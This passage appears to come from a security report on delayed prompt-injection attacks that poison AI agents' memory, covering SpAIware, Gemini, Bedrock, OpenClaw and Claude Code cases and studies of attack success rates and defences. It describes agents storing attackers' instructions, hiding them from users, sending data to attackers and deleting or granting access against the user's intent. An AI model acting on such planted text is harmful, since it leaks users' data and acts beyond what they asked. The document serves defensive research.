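Maloyan and Namiot describe a possible attack on OpenClaw that the owner unknowingly completes. An email recommends a daily "health check" and includes the attacker's web address, and the agent saves a summary of the email in memory. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from the email. The agent finds the note and creates a scheduled job that reports to the attacker's address. OpenClaw lets only the owner schedule jobs, but this doesn't prevent the attack because the owner asked for the job. Maloyan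 and Namiot traced the permissions through OpenClaw's source code but have not yet measured how often a model would carry out these steps.

### SpAIware and false memories in Gemini

In 2024 Johann Rehberger showed a delayed attack on ChatGPT's macOS app, described in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. When a user asked ChatGPT to read an untrusted web page or document, text in it made ChatGPT save an instruction to its memory. The instruction was to load an image, which could be invisible, from the attacker's server, with the conversation in the image's address. ChatGPT added its memories to every new chat, so the attacker received what the user typed and what ChatGPT answered in each one.

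OpenAI had known about the image channel since April 2023. That December it added a URL check to the web version, but the check ran in the application on the user's device, and the macOS version launched without it. In May 2024 Rehberger reported that a web page could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security issue. A month later he sent a demonstration of the full attack, including the data theft. OpenAI fixed the macOS application in September 2024, in version 1.2024.247.

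The fix closed the image channel, but untrusted pages and documents could still add memories, and Rehberger advised users to review what ChatGPT had stored. In October 2024, as Brodt and colleagues recount, a demonstration called ZombAI stored an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to keep fetching new commands from GitHub issues. With this method, an attacker doesn't have to decide in advance what to steal, because the stored text can be a harmless-looking instruction to check a page that the attacker can change at any time.

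Google tried to block the planting stage by generally keeping Gemini from using sensitive tools, including the one that saves memories, while it processes untrusted content. In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, Rehberger got around this by delaying the save until the user replied. A document about Einstein led Gemini to end its summary with an instruction to save certain facts if the user replied "yes", "sure" or "no", followed by an offer to tell the user more. When the user answered the offer, Gemini treated the answer as permission and saved the facts, which included a false nickname, an age of 102 and a belief that the earth is flat.

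This attack has two delays. The first lasts seconds, between reading the document and saving the memory, and it defeats a safeguard that applies only while Gemini is reading. The second may last months, until the user asks something that the false facts affect, such as the question about the user's age in Rehberger's demonstration. He showed that false facts can be planted and stored, but did not show any theft.

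The OECD's February 2025 incident summary, *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory*, overstates the problem by describing the corruption as permanent. Users can review what Gemini has saved, and Gemini shows a notice with a link to it when it saves something. Google rated the likelihood and impact as low, and Rehberger's account records no fix. Techzine reports that Google had earlier restricted the display of links in Gemini, which closed the known route for stealing data, but had done nothing further about delayed tool use.

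### A travel assistant with a poisoned summary

Rehberger had to persuade the model to call a memory tool. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that it could skip this step by attacking the summariser. In October 2025 Royce Lu and Jay Chen described a travel assistant they had built on Bedrock Agents using Amazon's Nova Premier model. It could book trips and read web pages.

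A web page about American national parks contained hidden text. At the end of a session, the summariser received the whole conversation, including the page. The hidden text imitated the formatting that marks where a conversation begins and ends, so part of the page appeared to belong to the summariser's own instructions instead of the conversation. The summariser then copied the attacker's instructions into the summary under an invented heading, "validation goal".

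The hidden text was written for the summariser, so the assistant did nothing unusual during that first session, and nothing in its answers would have alerted the user.

Several days later the user came back to book a trip. The harness had added the poisoned summary to the assistant's system instructions. The assistant made the booking, put the details in a web address on the attacker's server and opened it with its page-reading tool. The user saw only a normal confirmation.

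The attack required a user to give the assistant the attacker's link, and Unit 42 ran it with Bedrock's protections off. Amazon says developers can easily prevent this attack by turning on Bedrock's default pre-processing prompt, which checks whether input is safe, and its Guardrails filter against prompt attacks. Unit 42 agrees for the attack it demonstrated, but reports no test with the protections on. Neither Amazon nor Unit 42 considered the weakness a flaw in Bedrock itself, so Amazon did not change the product.

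### OpenClaw

OpenClaw gives an attacker more places to store an instruction. It runs continuously on the user's computer and takes requests through chat applications such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. It can read and write files and run commands. Besides MEMORY.md and its daily notes, it has a file called SOUL.md, which describes the agent's identity and the limits on its behaviour. The harness adds SOUL.md to the context in every interaction.

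The attack in Zenity's *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* hid instructions in a document that looked like ordinary business text. When an employee's agent, running on a model such as GPT-5.2, processed the document, it followed the instructions and added a Telegram bot controlled by the attacker as a new chat channel. From then on the attacker could message the agent as though he were its owner. The stored item was a line of configuration, which he could trigger at any time by sending a message.

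He then used this channel to protect his access. He had the agent create a scheduled task in Windows that rewrote SOUL.md every two minutes with text instructing the agent to fetch further instructions from his website. If the employee found and removed the Telegram bot, SOUL.md would still direct the agent to his website, and if she repaired SOUL.md, the task would soon overwrite it.

Zenity did not report how often the document worked or publish its text. The document only opened the channel, so the attack does not show that a document can get an agent to rewrite SOUL.md directly. Every step used an intended OpenClaw feature, so there was no ordinary software flaw to patch. Underhill (2026) wrote in *OpenClaw or Open Door?* on 4 February that there was no sign of anyone using the attack outside research.

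Lakera, another security firm, gradually got an OpenClaw agent to trust a stranger. Its researchers talked to the agent through Discord, a chat service, from an account with no special privileges. Over several conversations, the agent recorded in MEMORY.md that this user was trustworthy. The researchers then asked it to run a program they called a system update, and it did. The program gave them remote access to the test machine.

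The agent had stored an opinion about a person, with no command in it for a filter to find. Similar requests had failed before the researchers built up this trust, which suggests that the memory made the difference. But Lakera doesn't say how many attempts the researchers made, and the agent ran with administrator rights on a model that Lakera calls GPT-4.1-o-mini, apparently a small and fairly old one. A stronger model might have been harder to persuade. Lakera recommended restricting such agents and checking what they store, but reports no change to OpenClaw in response.

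OpenClaw's earlier documentation had a rule that should have made this harder. According to *Memory*, a copy of the documentation that darkfire514 posted online, the agent should load MEMORY.md only in the owner's private session and never in group chats. Either Lakera's version predated the rule or its Discord conversations didn't count as a group chat.

OpenClaw has since gained some defences. In the version of 27 April 2026 that Maloyan and Namiot examined, the harness wraps outside content in markers and adds a security warning for the model. It can also ask the owner to approve shell commands. But the markers serve only as information for the model, and no later part of the harness checks them before allowing an action. Whether the harness asks for approval depends on which tool the agent tries to use, not on what prompted the agent to use it.

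### MemoryTrap

Cisco's attack on Claude Code planted its instructions through an installation script rather than injected text. A user asked Claude Code to set up a project from an untrusted repository. Claude offered to install the packages the project needed, and the user agreed. During installation, one package ran a script that overwrote Claude's memory file for every project on the computer.

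The script also changed a global hook, a command that Claude Code runs before each prompt, adding the output to its context. It altered the computer's shell settings so that launching Claude Code would turn automatic memory back on if the user had turned it off. Any prompt in any project could then trigger the stored instructions, even after the computer restarted.

The researchers first stored a harmless instruction to begin every answer with a certain phrase, and Claude followed it on every prompt. They then stored bad security advice. When asked where to keep a secret key, Claude recommended putting it in the project's source code, where anyone with access to the code could find it, and gave no warning. The researchers didn't steal any data. An attacker could have, but he would already have had a program running on the user's machine, so he could have copied files without Claude's help.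 The poisoned memory would give him influence over Claude that would outlast the package and look like the user's own preferences.

Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of these memory files into the system prompt, the part of the context with the most authority, until Anthropic stopped this in version 2.1.50. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a member of the Cisco team, which had named the attack MemoryTrap, called the change the right fix for the attack path the team had found.

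The fix gives the stored text less authority but doesn't keep it out of the context. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code still loads its notes in every session. It delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message just after the system prompt, according to a help page. Anthropic also told Cisco that it fully trusts the user of the machine, so scripts running as that user are allowed to change settings and memories, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. This position is normal for a software company, but it is less reassuring when the agent suggests the installation and the user merely agrees.

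In the Help Net Security interview *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Cisco's Idan Habler argued that one poisoned memory can spread to other users and to subagents, the helper agents that a main agent gives work to. Cisco's own post demonstrates spread only between one user's projects and sessions. A poisoned memory could plausibly spread to colleagues if a team shares instruction files, but the post doesn't demonstrate this.

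### Is memory a fourth capability?

In January 2026, before Zenity and Lakera published their attacks, Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* argued that OpenClaw's persistent memory adds a fourth capability to the three in Willison's lethal trifecta. In its example, an attacker hides instructions in a "Good morning" message that somebody forwards on WhatsApp. The agent remembers the message, so the instructions are still available a week later. The company adds that OpenClaw stores web pages, the user's commands and the output of skills in the same way, with no record of how far to trust each one and no expiry date.

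The company also warns that an attacker could split an instruction into fragments that each look harmless. The fragments would enter memory separately, and the agent would later combine them. A filter that examines one message at a time would miss the instruction.

The post supports these claims with reasoning but no experiment. (It also misdates Willison's term to July 2025.) The week-long delay is plausible, because Unit 42, part of the same company, had already shown a delay of several days on Bedrock. The claim about fragments is more doubtful, because the agent has to save every piece in a usable form, recall them together and understand how they fit. If it has to search for three fragments and finds each one half the time, independently, it will find all three only one time in eight. An agent whose memory is always loaded wouldn't need to search, but the model would still have to assemble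 the instruction. Lakera's test is the closest of these demonstrations, but it built up trust over several conversations and did not assemble a command.

Removing any of Willison's three capabilities prevents the theft, but removing memory doesn't, so memory isn't a fourth. The GitHub and Supabase attacks, for example, each took only one session. With SpAIware, OpenAI stopped the theft that Rehberger had demonstrated by closing the image channel, even though it left memory open to attackers. Rehberger noted, however, that some information could still get past the check on addresses.

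Memory is therefore better described as an amplifier, and Palo Alto Networks calls it an "accelerant" in the same post. It directly strengthens two of the three capabilities. Stored notes are private data. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool*, for example, reports a flaw, since fixed by Google, that let an attacker steal a user's saved information and location through Gemini's web browsing. Notes that came from an outsider's text are also untrusted content, though the harness may not label them that way. Memory doesn't provide an outbound channel, but a planted note can make the agent use one repeatedly, as SpAIware did in every new conversation.

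Palo Alto Networks' longer list, which adds persistent memory to the three capabilities, still has a practical use. A careful user might split the original three between sessions, reading strangers' messages in one and handling confidential files in another. This protects her only if nothing passes between the sessions, and shared memory can carry a planted instruction from one to the other. She therefore needs to check for shared memory, even though an attacker can steal data without it.

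## How often delayed attacks succeed, and what reduces them

Rehberger, Unit 42 and Zenity showed that a planted instruction can take effect in a later session, but their demonstrations don't establish how often such attacks succeed. Other researchers have since run delayed attacks thousands of times on dozens of models and found success rates from zero to 100 per cent. Much of that variation comes from how they designed the tests.

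### Three rates that multiply

In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran 486 test cases on five models. Each model controlled an agent similar to OpenClaw, with persistent memory, a folder of files and 14 tools, in an e-commerce, travel or finance setting. In the first session, the agent received the attacker's request and could save something. The researchers then discarded the conversation, keeping only what the agent had stored. In a new session, the agent received an ordinary request from the victim.

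They measured how often the agent stored the attacker's text (the write rate), how often the stored text came back into the context (the return rate) and how often the agent then did what the attacker wanted (the action rate). Each rate counts only the attempts that got through the stage before, so the three multiply:

overall success = write rate × return rate × action rate

For DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the e-commerce setting, this gives:

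97.5% × 98.7% × 68.8% ≈ 66.2%

Attacks on two models can have similar overall success rates but fail at different stages. In the same setting, GLM-5.1 stored the attacker's text only 37.0 per cent of the time but acted on it every time it came back from memory, so the attack succeeded 34.6 per cent of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, stored the text 96.3 per cent of the time but acted on only 39.6 per cent of what came back, so the attack succeeded 28.4 per cent of the time. An attacker who found a better way to get text into memory could nearly triple the success rate against GLM-5.1 but would gain almost nothing against Llama.

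Across all models and settings, the attack succeeded 41.9 per cent of the time. (Multiplying the three average rates gives a slightly different figure, about 43 per cent, because the product of averages differs from the average of products.) When the agent failed to store the text, it had usually refused outright. In 79.4 per cent of the cases where the agent stored the text but didn't retrieve it, it never searched its memory. This failure to search is weak protection, since a developer who makes the agent better at remembering things will remove it.

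### Loaded notes, searched notes and false facts

Stored text always returned to the agent's context when the harness loaded it automatically, and about half the time when the agent had to search for it. If the other two rates stayed the same, moving notes from automatic loading to search would roughly halve the attacker's success rate. But the agent might fail to find the user's genuine notes just as often.

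If an agent searches its memory, an attacker can also improve the odds of success by wording false memories to resemble the questions a user is likely to ask. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) had one language model reword each false memory until it resembled such questions, while a second model checked that the meaning hadn't changed. The attacker can do this without seeing the user's memory.

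The content of the planted text mattered even more in the tests by Xie and colleagues. False facts succeeded 73.6 per cent of the time, attempts to change the agent's actions 35.5 per cent, and attempts to change its preferences only 6.8 per cent. False facts may succeed more because the agent often has nothing to check them against. A planted preference has to replace the criteria the agent already uses to choose, and agents that saw the planted text but did not obey it had most often kept their original criteria.

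The 6.8 per cent figure offers little reassurance. *MemHarmBench* also tested a planted preference, a rule to put a particular option first in a ranking, and Claude Code running on GPT-5 followed the rule in 70 per cent of the cases where it had stored it. In that test, the user had asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, so the attacker's preference looked like something the user wanted.

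### Refusing an instruction now and obeying it later

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, compared delayed attacks with immediate ones in 1,896 cases on seven models. The attacker's instructions arrived in a tool's output. When the instructions were for a harmful action during the same request, the models complied 8.8 per cent of the time on average. When they were for a harmful action during a later request, the attack succeeded 32.4 per cent of the time through memory and 39.2 per cent through saved skills.

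For some models, the difference was far larger than average. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 6.2 per cent of the immediate instructions and 92.6 per cent of those planted in a skill. A skill tells the agent how to do a kind of task, so an instruction planted there sits among others that the agent is supposed to follow. A low score on ordinary prompt injection is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will obey instructions planted in its own notes.

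The main test apparently put both requests in the same session, so those figures describe a delay between requests. Li and colleagues separately tested two models across sessions. They took the runs in which the model had stored the planted instructions without carrying out the attack, and gave it another request in a fresh session. For Qwen3.5-Plus, success with instructions stored in memory rose from 41.0 to 85.6 per cent of the runs that had stored them. With instructions stored in skills, it rose only from 27.2 to 28.6 per cent. For the smaller Qwen3.5-Flash, success with memory rose from 8.5 to 18.3 per cent.

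The three-rate formula counts only one chance to act, but a note that stays in memory gets many. If a stored note worked 10 per cent of the time in each session, and the sessions were independent, the chance of it working at least once in ten sessions would be about 65 per cent. Real sessions aren't independent, as the flat result for skills shows, but a success rate measured over one later session will usually understate an attacker's chance of success over several.

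The same study found that an attack can succeed even when the attacker lacks necessary details, because the planted instruction can make the agent ask the user for them. In one run, a user asked Qwen3.5-Plus for nearby coffee shops. The agent asked for the ID of a private code repository and the name of a collaborator, gave that person access and then listed the coffee shops. Such attacks succeeded 39.0 per cent of the time when delayed and delivered through skills, compared with 0.5 per cent when immediate. However, a language model played the user and supplied the details, and a real person might question why the assistant needed a repository ID to find coffee shops.

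False facts again succeeded more often than instructions. In one case, a user asked the agent to remove a discontinued product from an online shop, and the agent deleted a different product because the attacker had changed the discontinued product's ID in the saved information. Checking which tool the agent used would not have detected the attack, because the user had asked for a deletion.

In the main test, language models simulated both the tools and the user, which may have changed how the agents behaved. Li and colleagues repeated the attack in OpenCode, a real coding agent, with working files, databases and web requests in isolated workspaces. It succeeded 40.0 per cent of the time with Qwen3.5-Plus and 39.3 per cent with DeepSeek-V3.2. Simulated tools therefore probably don't explain the high rates, although a cooperative simulated user still answered the agent's questions.

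### Storing an instruction without acting on it

An agent that has stored a hostile instruction but not acted on it may have rejected the instruction, or may not yet have had occasion to follow it. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, tried to distinguish these two cases in 29 hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The user asked the agent to find and save the company's compliance rules. The document collection contained a fake memo requiring the agent to forward all outgoing email to an outside auditor, whose address belonged to the attacker. After two unrelated sessions, the user asked the agent to draft a project update.

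Seven of the 29 models sent the email to the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, and eleven more did so in some runs. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did so in 40 runs each, although they had usually stored the attacker's address.

The user had asked those three models only for a draft, and they had sent almost no email to anyone. Leong then supplied the project news and asked them to send the update. GPT-5.4 copied in the attacker in all 20 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in five of 20 and Haiku 4.5 in six of 20, so their earlier zeros were not evidence of safety. Because he changed two things at once, the test can't separate the effect of the supplied news from that of the request to send.

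Whether the attack succeeded depended largely on what the model had written in its memory. GPT-5.6 Sol and Haiku 4.5 sent the email to the attacker in 11 of the 17 runs where the memory held a plain instruction to forward mail. They sent it to the attacker in none of the other 23 runs, where the memory held a warning, a note to verify the address first, or no mention of the address.

Most of Anthropic's larger models stopped the attack at the writing stage. Claude Opus 4.5 saved nothing and usually explained that it was refusing. Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 sometimes saved the attacker's address, but only inside a security warning. Leong couldn't assess Opus 5, because a content filter ended every session in which the model retrieved a document.

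His own earlier results show that a faulty test can produce a low attack success rate. In a first screening, no model emailed the attacker in 210 runs, but the document collection was empty, so the models never saw the attack. In a later version, a faulty memory tool saved a label but discarded the instruction. GPT-5.1 emailed the attacker in none of ten runs with the fault and in all ten without it.

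### Why the figures disagree

In one set of tests, a delayed attack using a single email succeeded in most cases. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model called MemGhost to write an email that would plant a false memory in an agent. They trained it against a replica agent, rewarding it when the replica saved the memory and didn't mention it to the user. They then sent the finished emails through a real mail server to agents that MemGhost had never interacted with. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, didn't mention it to the user and acted on it in a new session. The attack succeeded in 87.5 per cent of 56 cases with OpenClaw on GPT-5.4, and in 71.4 per cent with Anthropic's Claude Code software kit on Sonnet 4.6.

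| Study | The agent's task when it met the attacker's text | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Respond to the attacker's own request | False fact, changed preference or unwanted action in a new session | 41.9% of attempts |
| Li and colleagues | Use a tool that returned the text | Harmful action during a later request | 32.4% through memory, 39.2% through skills |
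| *MemHarmBench* | Adopt an imported workflow convention | The attacker's choice in the finished work | 59–76% of stored rules |
| Leong | Save any compliance rules it found | Email to the attacker | 0–100%, depending on the model |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Process a document | Reply or action based on the false memory | 41.0–73.9% for replies, up to 66% for actions |
| Zhang and colleagues | Deal with an inbox | False memory stored, hidden and later used | 87.5% and 71.4% |

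(The figures for planted instructions from Li and colleagues leave out their tests of false facts and missing details.)

The studies disagree partly because they use different denominators. The 59 to 76 per cent in *MemHarmBench* covers only cases in which the agent had already stored the rule, which happened in 75 to 92 per cent of attempts. Multiplying the two rates for each set-up gives 49 to 63 per cent of all attempts, closer to the overall average that Xie and colleagues report.

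How directly the user told the agent to save things also matters. In *MemHarmBench* the user asked the agent to adopt the convention, and could ask again in the same session if the agent failed to save it the first time. Leong's user asked the agent to save whatever rules it found. An agent that obeys such a request is partly following its user, so these tests are better evidence of what happens after storage than of how easily a stranger can get something stored.

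But Zhang and colleagues got high rates even though the user had not asked the agent to remember anything, so the attacker's effort probably matters as well. Three of the studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, with very different results. In Leong's test, it never stored the forwarding instruction in ten runs. Pulipaka and colleagues used one reusable attack text, refined by trial and error, and got Sonnet 4.6 to store only 15 of 200 memories meant to change an agent's actions. The same text worked up to 99.8 per cent of the time on GPT-5.5. MemGhost, which wrote a new email for each false memory, succeeded from start to finish in 71.4 per cent of cases on Sonnet 4.6.

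The targets also differed, since MemGhost planted false facts and preferences, which are less suspicious than an instruction to forward all mail to a stranger. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a model that refuses one fixed text will refuse a better one. *The Attacker Moves Second* found the same problem with defences against ordinary injections.

Most of these successful attacks weren't thefts, either. *MemHarmBench* counts a wrong name in an expense summary as a success, and Pulipaka and colleagues count a false belief that affects a reply. Leong's test is the closest to Nadia's case on Day 20, because an attack succeeded only if the agent sent an email to the attacker's address. But the email system was simulated, and with the hosted models any email to that address counted, whatever it contained.

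The user might not notice the attack. In about 56 per cent of the *MemHarmBench* cases with a stored rule, the agent followed the attacker's instructions while also completing the user's task and behaving normally throughout.

### What supports "weeks"?

These studies measure delay in sessions or requests, and none describes testing whether a planted instruction still works after an agent has been left alone for weeks. Among the demonstrations described earlier, Unit 42's travel assistant had the longest delay, at several days.

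Li and colleagues extended one test to 20 requests. The attack success rate fell from 62.7 to 40.7 per cent when the attacker's text was in the conversation history, but only from 68.5 to 63.1 per cent when it was in a skill. All the cases involved false facts, so the test doesn't show how long a planted instruction lasts.

*MemHarmBench* provides more direct evidence. The agent stored the attacker's ranking rule, then worked through zero, two or four unrelated sessions before the test. Over four sessions, the share of stored rules that still affected the ranking fell from 70 to 60 per cent with GPT-5, and from 62.5 to 50 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the same proportion were lost every four sessions, about a third of the stored rules would still work after 20 sessions with GPT-5, and a fifth with Gemini. That extrapolation is shaky because the decline wasn't steady. For each model,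 nine cases that had succeeded with no delay failed after four sessions, while three changed from failure to success.

Leong's attack still worked after two intervening sessions, but the fake memorandum stayed in the document collection throughout. In 1,480 of 2,520 runs on models he ran himself, the agent searched the collection again during those sessions and could have read the memorandum a second time. He also varied the date shown to some models, but this tests whether they react to a date, not whether memory lasts.

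The better argument that a planted instruction can take effect weeks later comes from how products store text. Bedrock can keep session summaries for up to a year, and the attacker doesn't have to do anything in the meantime. Claude Code and OpenClaw both limit how much of their notes they load, so an entry may stop being loaded sooner than that. However, OpenClaw's dreaming process could preserve a planted instruction that looks useful.

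A planted instruction might also renew itself. Yang and colleagues' *Zombie Agents* (2026) studies what it calls self-reinforcing injections, in which the agent's own memory updates help keep the attacker in control. Such text could stay in memory even when a size limit would remove an ordinary note.

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tests planted instructions that wait until the user discusses a subject such as health or tax. Whether a user can find such an instruction by hand depends on the type of memory. A user can open and read a notes file, but the paper points out that an attack stored in a vector database leaves no trace the user can inspect. The attack stays active in every later session until somebody removes it.

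Weeks of delay are therefore plausible for an always-loaded note that nobody edits, but researchers haven't measured how often one lasts that long.

### Filters at the door

*The Price of Safety* (2026) sorts memory defences by whether they act before the agent stores something, when a search returns it, or just before it affects a decision. Filters can act at any of these points and are the easiest defence to add to an existing agent.

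Xie and colleagues tested four openly available filters on their attacks. The filters detected between 0.0 and 14.8 per cent of the attacks in the first session, and between 0.4 and 36.2 per cent when the stored text reappeared in the later session, just before the attacks would take effect. Even the best of the four, PIGuard, missed almost two-thirds at that later stage. These are small, general-purpose filters, and a commercial product might do better.

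A filter also has to examine the attacker's text. Leong tested two filters that checked only the user's question, and neither helped, because the attack was in a retrieved document, a fake memorandum. Two others examined the memorandum but passed it every time. One used a classifier trained on at most 60 examples, the other used a very small language model, and the memorandum looked like an ordinary company rule. When he showed it to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each flagged it in all 50 trials, with no false alarms on ten harmless documents. This suggests that a capable model could detect such attacks, but every trial used the same memorandum, and nobody had rewritten it to fool those models.

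False facts are harder to filter because they needn't contain any instruction. The memory system in *Utility Under Attack* (2026) screened everything before saving it. The screen caught 83.2 per cent of indirect prompt injections and flagged only 1.5 per cent of harmless text full of suspicious words. But planted false statements amounting to 1.2 per cent of the stored text cut the system's accuracy on a standard test of memory from 85.0 to 30.0 per cent.

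Approving each write is a stricter form of filtering. Li and colleagues tested an automated version, in which a monitoring model examined tool results and could block any proposed change to memory or skills. Across four models, it cut the attack success rate from 31.8 to 16.4 per cent. Adding cautious instructions to the agent's prompt cut the rate to 21.4 per cent, and a filter that marked unsafe tool results cut it to 19.8 per cent. The monitor worked best overall, but the filter worked slightly better for Qwen3.5-Flash.

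Halving the rate is useful, but about one attack in six still succeeds. A person could approve the writes instead, and would at least know whether the practice has an archive address. But she would see many harmless requests for each hostile one, and might approve a planted rule that looked like office routine. *MemHarmBench* explicitly allows for attacks that succeed because the user unwittingly authorises them.

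### Restricting what memory can return

The most effective of Leong's six defences let the agent save memories but removed the tool for reading them back. He tested it on nine models that anyone can download and run. The attack succeeded in 88.6 per cent of runs without a defence and 11.1 per cent with this one. All the successes with the defence came from one model, but that result didn't recur when he restarted the software.

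Memory is of little use to an agent that can't read it, but Leong didn't measure how much the restriction harmed tasks that needed memory. In the attacked runs, one model, Qwen2.5-72B, stopped when it couldn't find the missing tool, so it never wrote the user's email.

The restriction can also fail if the attacker's text is available elsewhere. When some models couldn't read the stored rule, they searched the company's documents, found the fake memorandum again and followed it. On Amazon's hosting service, the attack still succeeded in 39 of 40 runs with Mistral Large 3, 22 of 40 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 13 of 40 with GLM-5. In a separate test on two OpenAI models, also removing document search stopped the attack in all 905 runs, though Leong did those runs before he fixed the fault in his memory tool.

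Deleting the planted note after an attack isn't enough if the agent can still read the email or document that produced it. Storing outsiders' documents separately from the company's own rules would help only if the agent's searches also kept the two apart.

Deleting notes after a set period limits how long a planted instruction can stay in memory. If Nadia's assistant deleted every note after 14 days, it would have removed the instruction planted on Day 1 before she wrote her proposal on Day 20. But she would also have to tell it every fortnight which clients want PDFs. *Forget to Improve* (2026) tested a more selective approach, in which the agent has limited room for memories and scores them partly on their usefulness and origin. Within three rounds, the presence of admitted planted entries fell to a fifth of its original level, while genuine entries stayed. Rounds don't measure calendar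 time, though, and a planted entry that looked useful might last longer.

### Checking where an instruction came from

A harness can record the origin of each memory and use that record to decide what the memory may influence. Telling the model about the origin achieves little. Leong labeled recalled text as unvalidated and from sandboxed memory, but both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.1 still emailed the attacker in all 50 runs. A prompt that forbade the agent to follow email rules from memory stopped the attack completely on GPT-5.1 but had no effect on GPT-4.1-mini.

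Software can enforce the label instead. In *Forget to Improve*, planted entries succeeded about 80 per cent of the time when the memory system scored them only for usefulness, and never when it also penalised doubtful origin. The test setup almost guaranteed the second result, because every planted entry came with an accurate record of its origin and so scored below the threshold. Some attacks succeeded when the attacker could forge that record to make an entry look like the agent's own work.

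The penalty for untrusted sources also has to be the right size. *Utility Under Attack* ranked memories by a weighted sum of relevance and trust. Suppose, with invented numbers, that relevance runs from 0.5 to 0.8 and an outsider's text loses 0.4 points. Then a client's most relevant email scores 0.4, below the user's least relevant note at 0.5, and the agent never sees the email. In the experiment, a similar effect excluded every memory needed to answer 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4.2 per cent, far below its level under the attack alone. The paper proposes but does not implement a ranking that reserves some places in the results for each kind of source.

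*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) rates each memory entry by trust in its source and trust in its content, then uses the lower of the two. A confident, well-written entry from an unknown source therefore gets no more trust than the source itself. The paper reports that systems that judge trust from content alone can wrongly trust text just because it sounds confident.

Other checks can miss false memories. Some systems attach a cryptographic signature to each memory, but as *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) explains, a signature proves only which component wrote the entry, not that the entry is true. A hijacked plug-in that is allowed to write memories will produce valid signatures for false ones. Other systems look for entries that disagree with the rest, and *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that this fails when an attacker plants enough consistent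 entries to form the majority.

Louck (2026), as described in *Ground Truth First* (2026), found that text can also lose its origin label when the agent summarizes it, when a trusted tool repeats it, or when fake corroboration supports it. Louck's remedy permanently ties a memory's authority to its original source, and reportedly reduced attack success to zero.

A provenance gate checks such a label just before the agent acts. The harness blocks the action if the memory that prompted it came from a source without the authority to order it. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) combines a gate of this kind with summaries that keep their sources' labels. The gate can't work if a summary drops the label, and without the gate, the decision is left to the model.

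Leong tested a simpler gate, in which software removed any email address the user hadn't typed in the current message, along with any forwarding instruction, when the agent recalled a memory. This reduced the attack success rate from 100 per cent to zero on three models, with 40 runs each, and the agent could still use the rest of its memory. He describes it as a proof of concept, since an attacker could disguise the address and the gate doesn't clean text that the agent retrieves from documents. It also removes legitimate addresses, so Nadia would have to type her accountant's address every time she wanted to email him.

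Such a gate would have stopped the theft from Nadia on Day 20, because she never typed the archive address in her request. A gate based on origin labels might not have stopped it, because she had pasted the contractor's message into the session herself. Unless the harness treated pasted text differently from typed text, it would have recorded the instruction as hers.

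## Removing one capability, asking for approval, and harms that need only two

If an attacker needs all three capabilities to steal data, the obvious rule is that no agent should hold all three. Nadia's assistant does, because she asks it to read strangers' mail, search the practice's files and send replies. She could remove one capability, or keep all three and approve the assistant's actions. Both options have gaps, and an attacker who can't steal anything may still do damage.

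### Chromium's rule and Meta's

Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, has had a similar rule since 2019. Under *The Rule Of 2*, code may have no more than two of three properties: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. In an unsafe language, such as C++, a programmer's mistake can let an attacker corrupt the computer's memory. As of March 2019, memory corruption was the obvious cause of about 125 of Chromium's 130 public critical-severity bugs. The security team generally rejects a new feature that has all three properties. The developer can then rewrite the code in a safer language, run it in a sandbox with few privileges, or accept input only from a source whose identity the browser can prove.

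In October 2025 Meta published a version for AI agents, inspired by both Chromium's rule and Willison's trifecta. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent may have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it can have access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally

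Changing state means altering something through a write action, such as deleting a file or making a booking. Meta says an agent that needs all three properties without starting a new session (one with a fresh context window) must not operate autonomously and needs at least supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta claims only that the rule prevents the most serious consequences of prompt injection.

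Meta's rule is broader than Willison's trifecta because it covers sensitive systems as well as private data, and state changes as well as external communication. It therefore applies to an agent that could wipe a company's live database without leaking any of it.

The comparison with Chromium is imperfect, however. A Chromium developer can remove the underlying weakness by switching to a safer language, but an agent's weakness is its model's tendency to follow instructions in whatever it reads, and every available model has that tendency. If the model counts as the unsafe language, Chromium's rule allows an agent to have untrusted input or high privilege but not both, which is stricter than Meta's rule.

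### Three agents under Meta's rule

Meta applies its rule to several hypothetical agents. The table gives one configuration for each of three.

| Agent | What Meta restricts | How |
|---|---|---|
| Email assistant | Communication | It sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft |
| Web researcher | Private data | Its browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logins |
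| Coding agent inside a company | Untrusted input | A filter checks who wrote each piece of text before the agent reads it |

Meta also suggests that the email assistant could read only mail from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, or work in a test environment with no sensitive data. Neither configuration suits Nadia, who gets enquiries from strangers and needs help with her real mail. The configuration in the table suits her better, although the assistant could still send secrets to a trusted recipient, as in the example from Qu and colleagues. Meta's wording covers changes of state as well as sending, so the assistant would also need approval to delete a message or accept an appointment.

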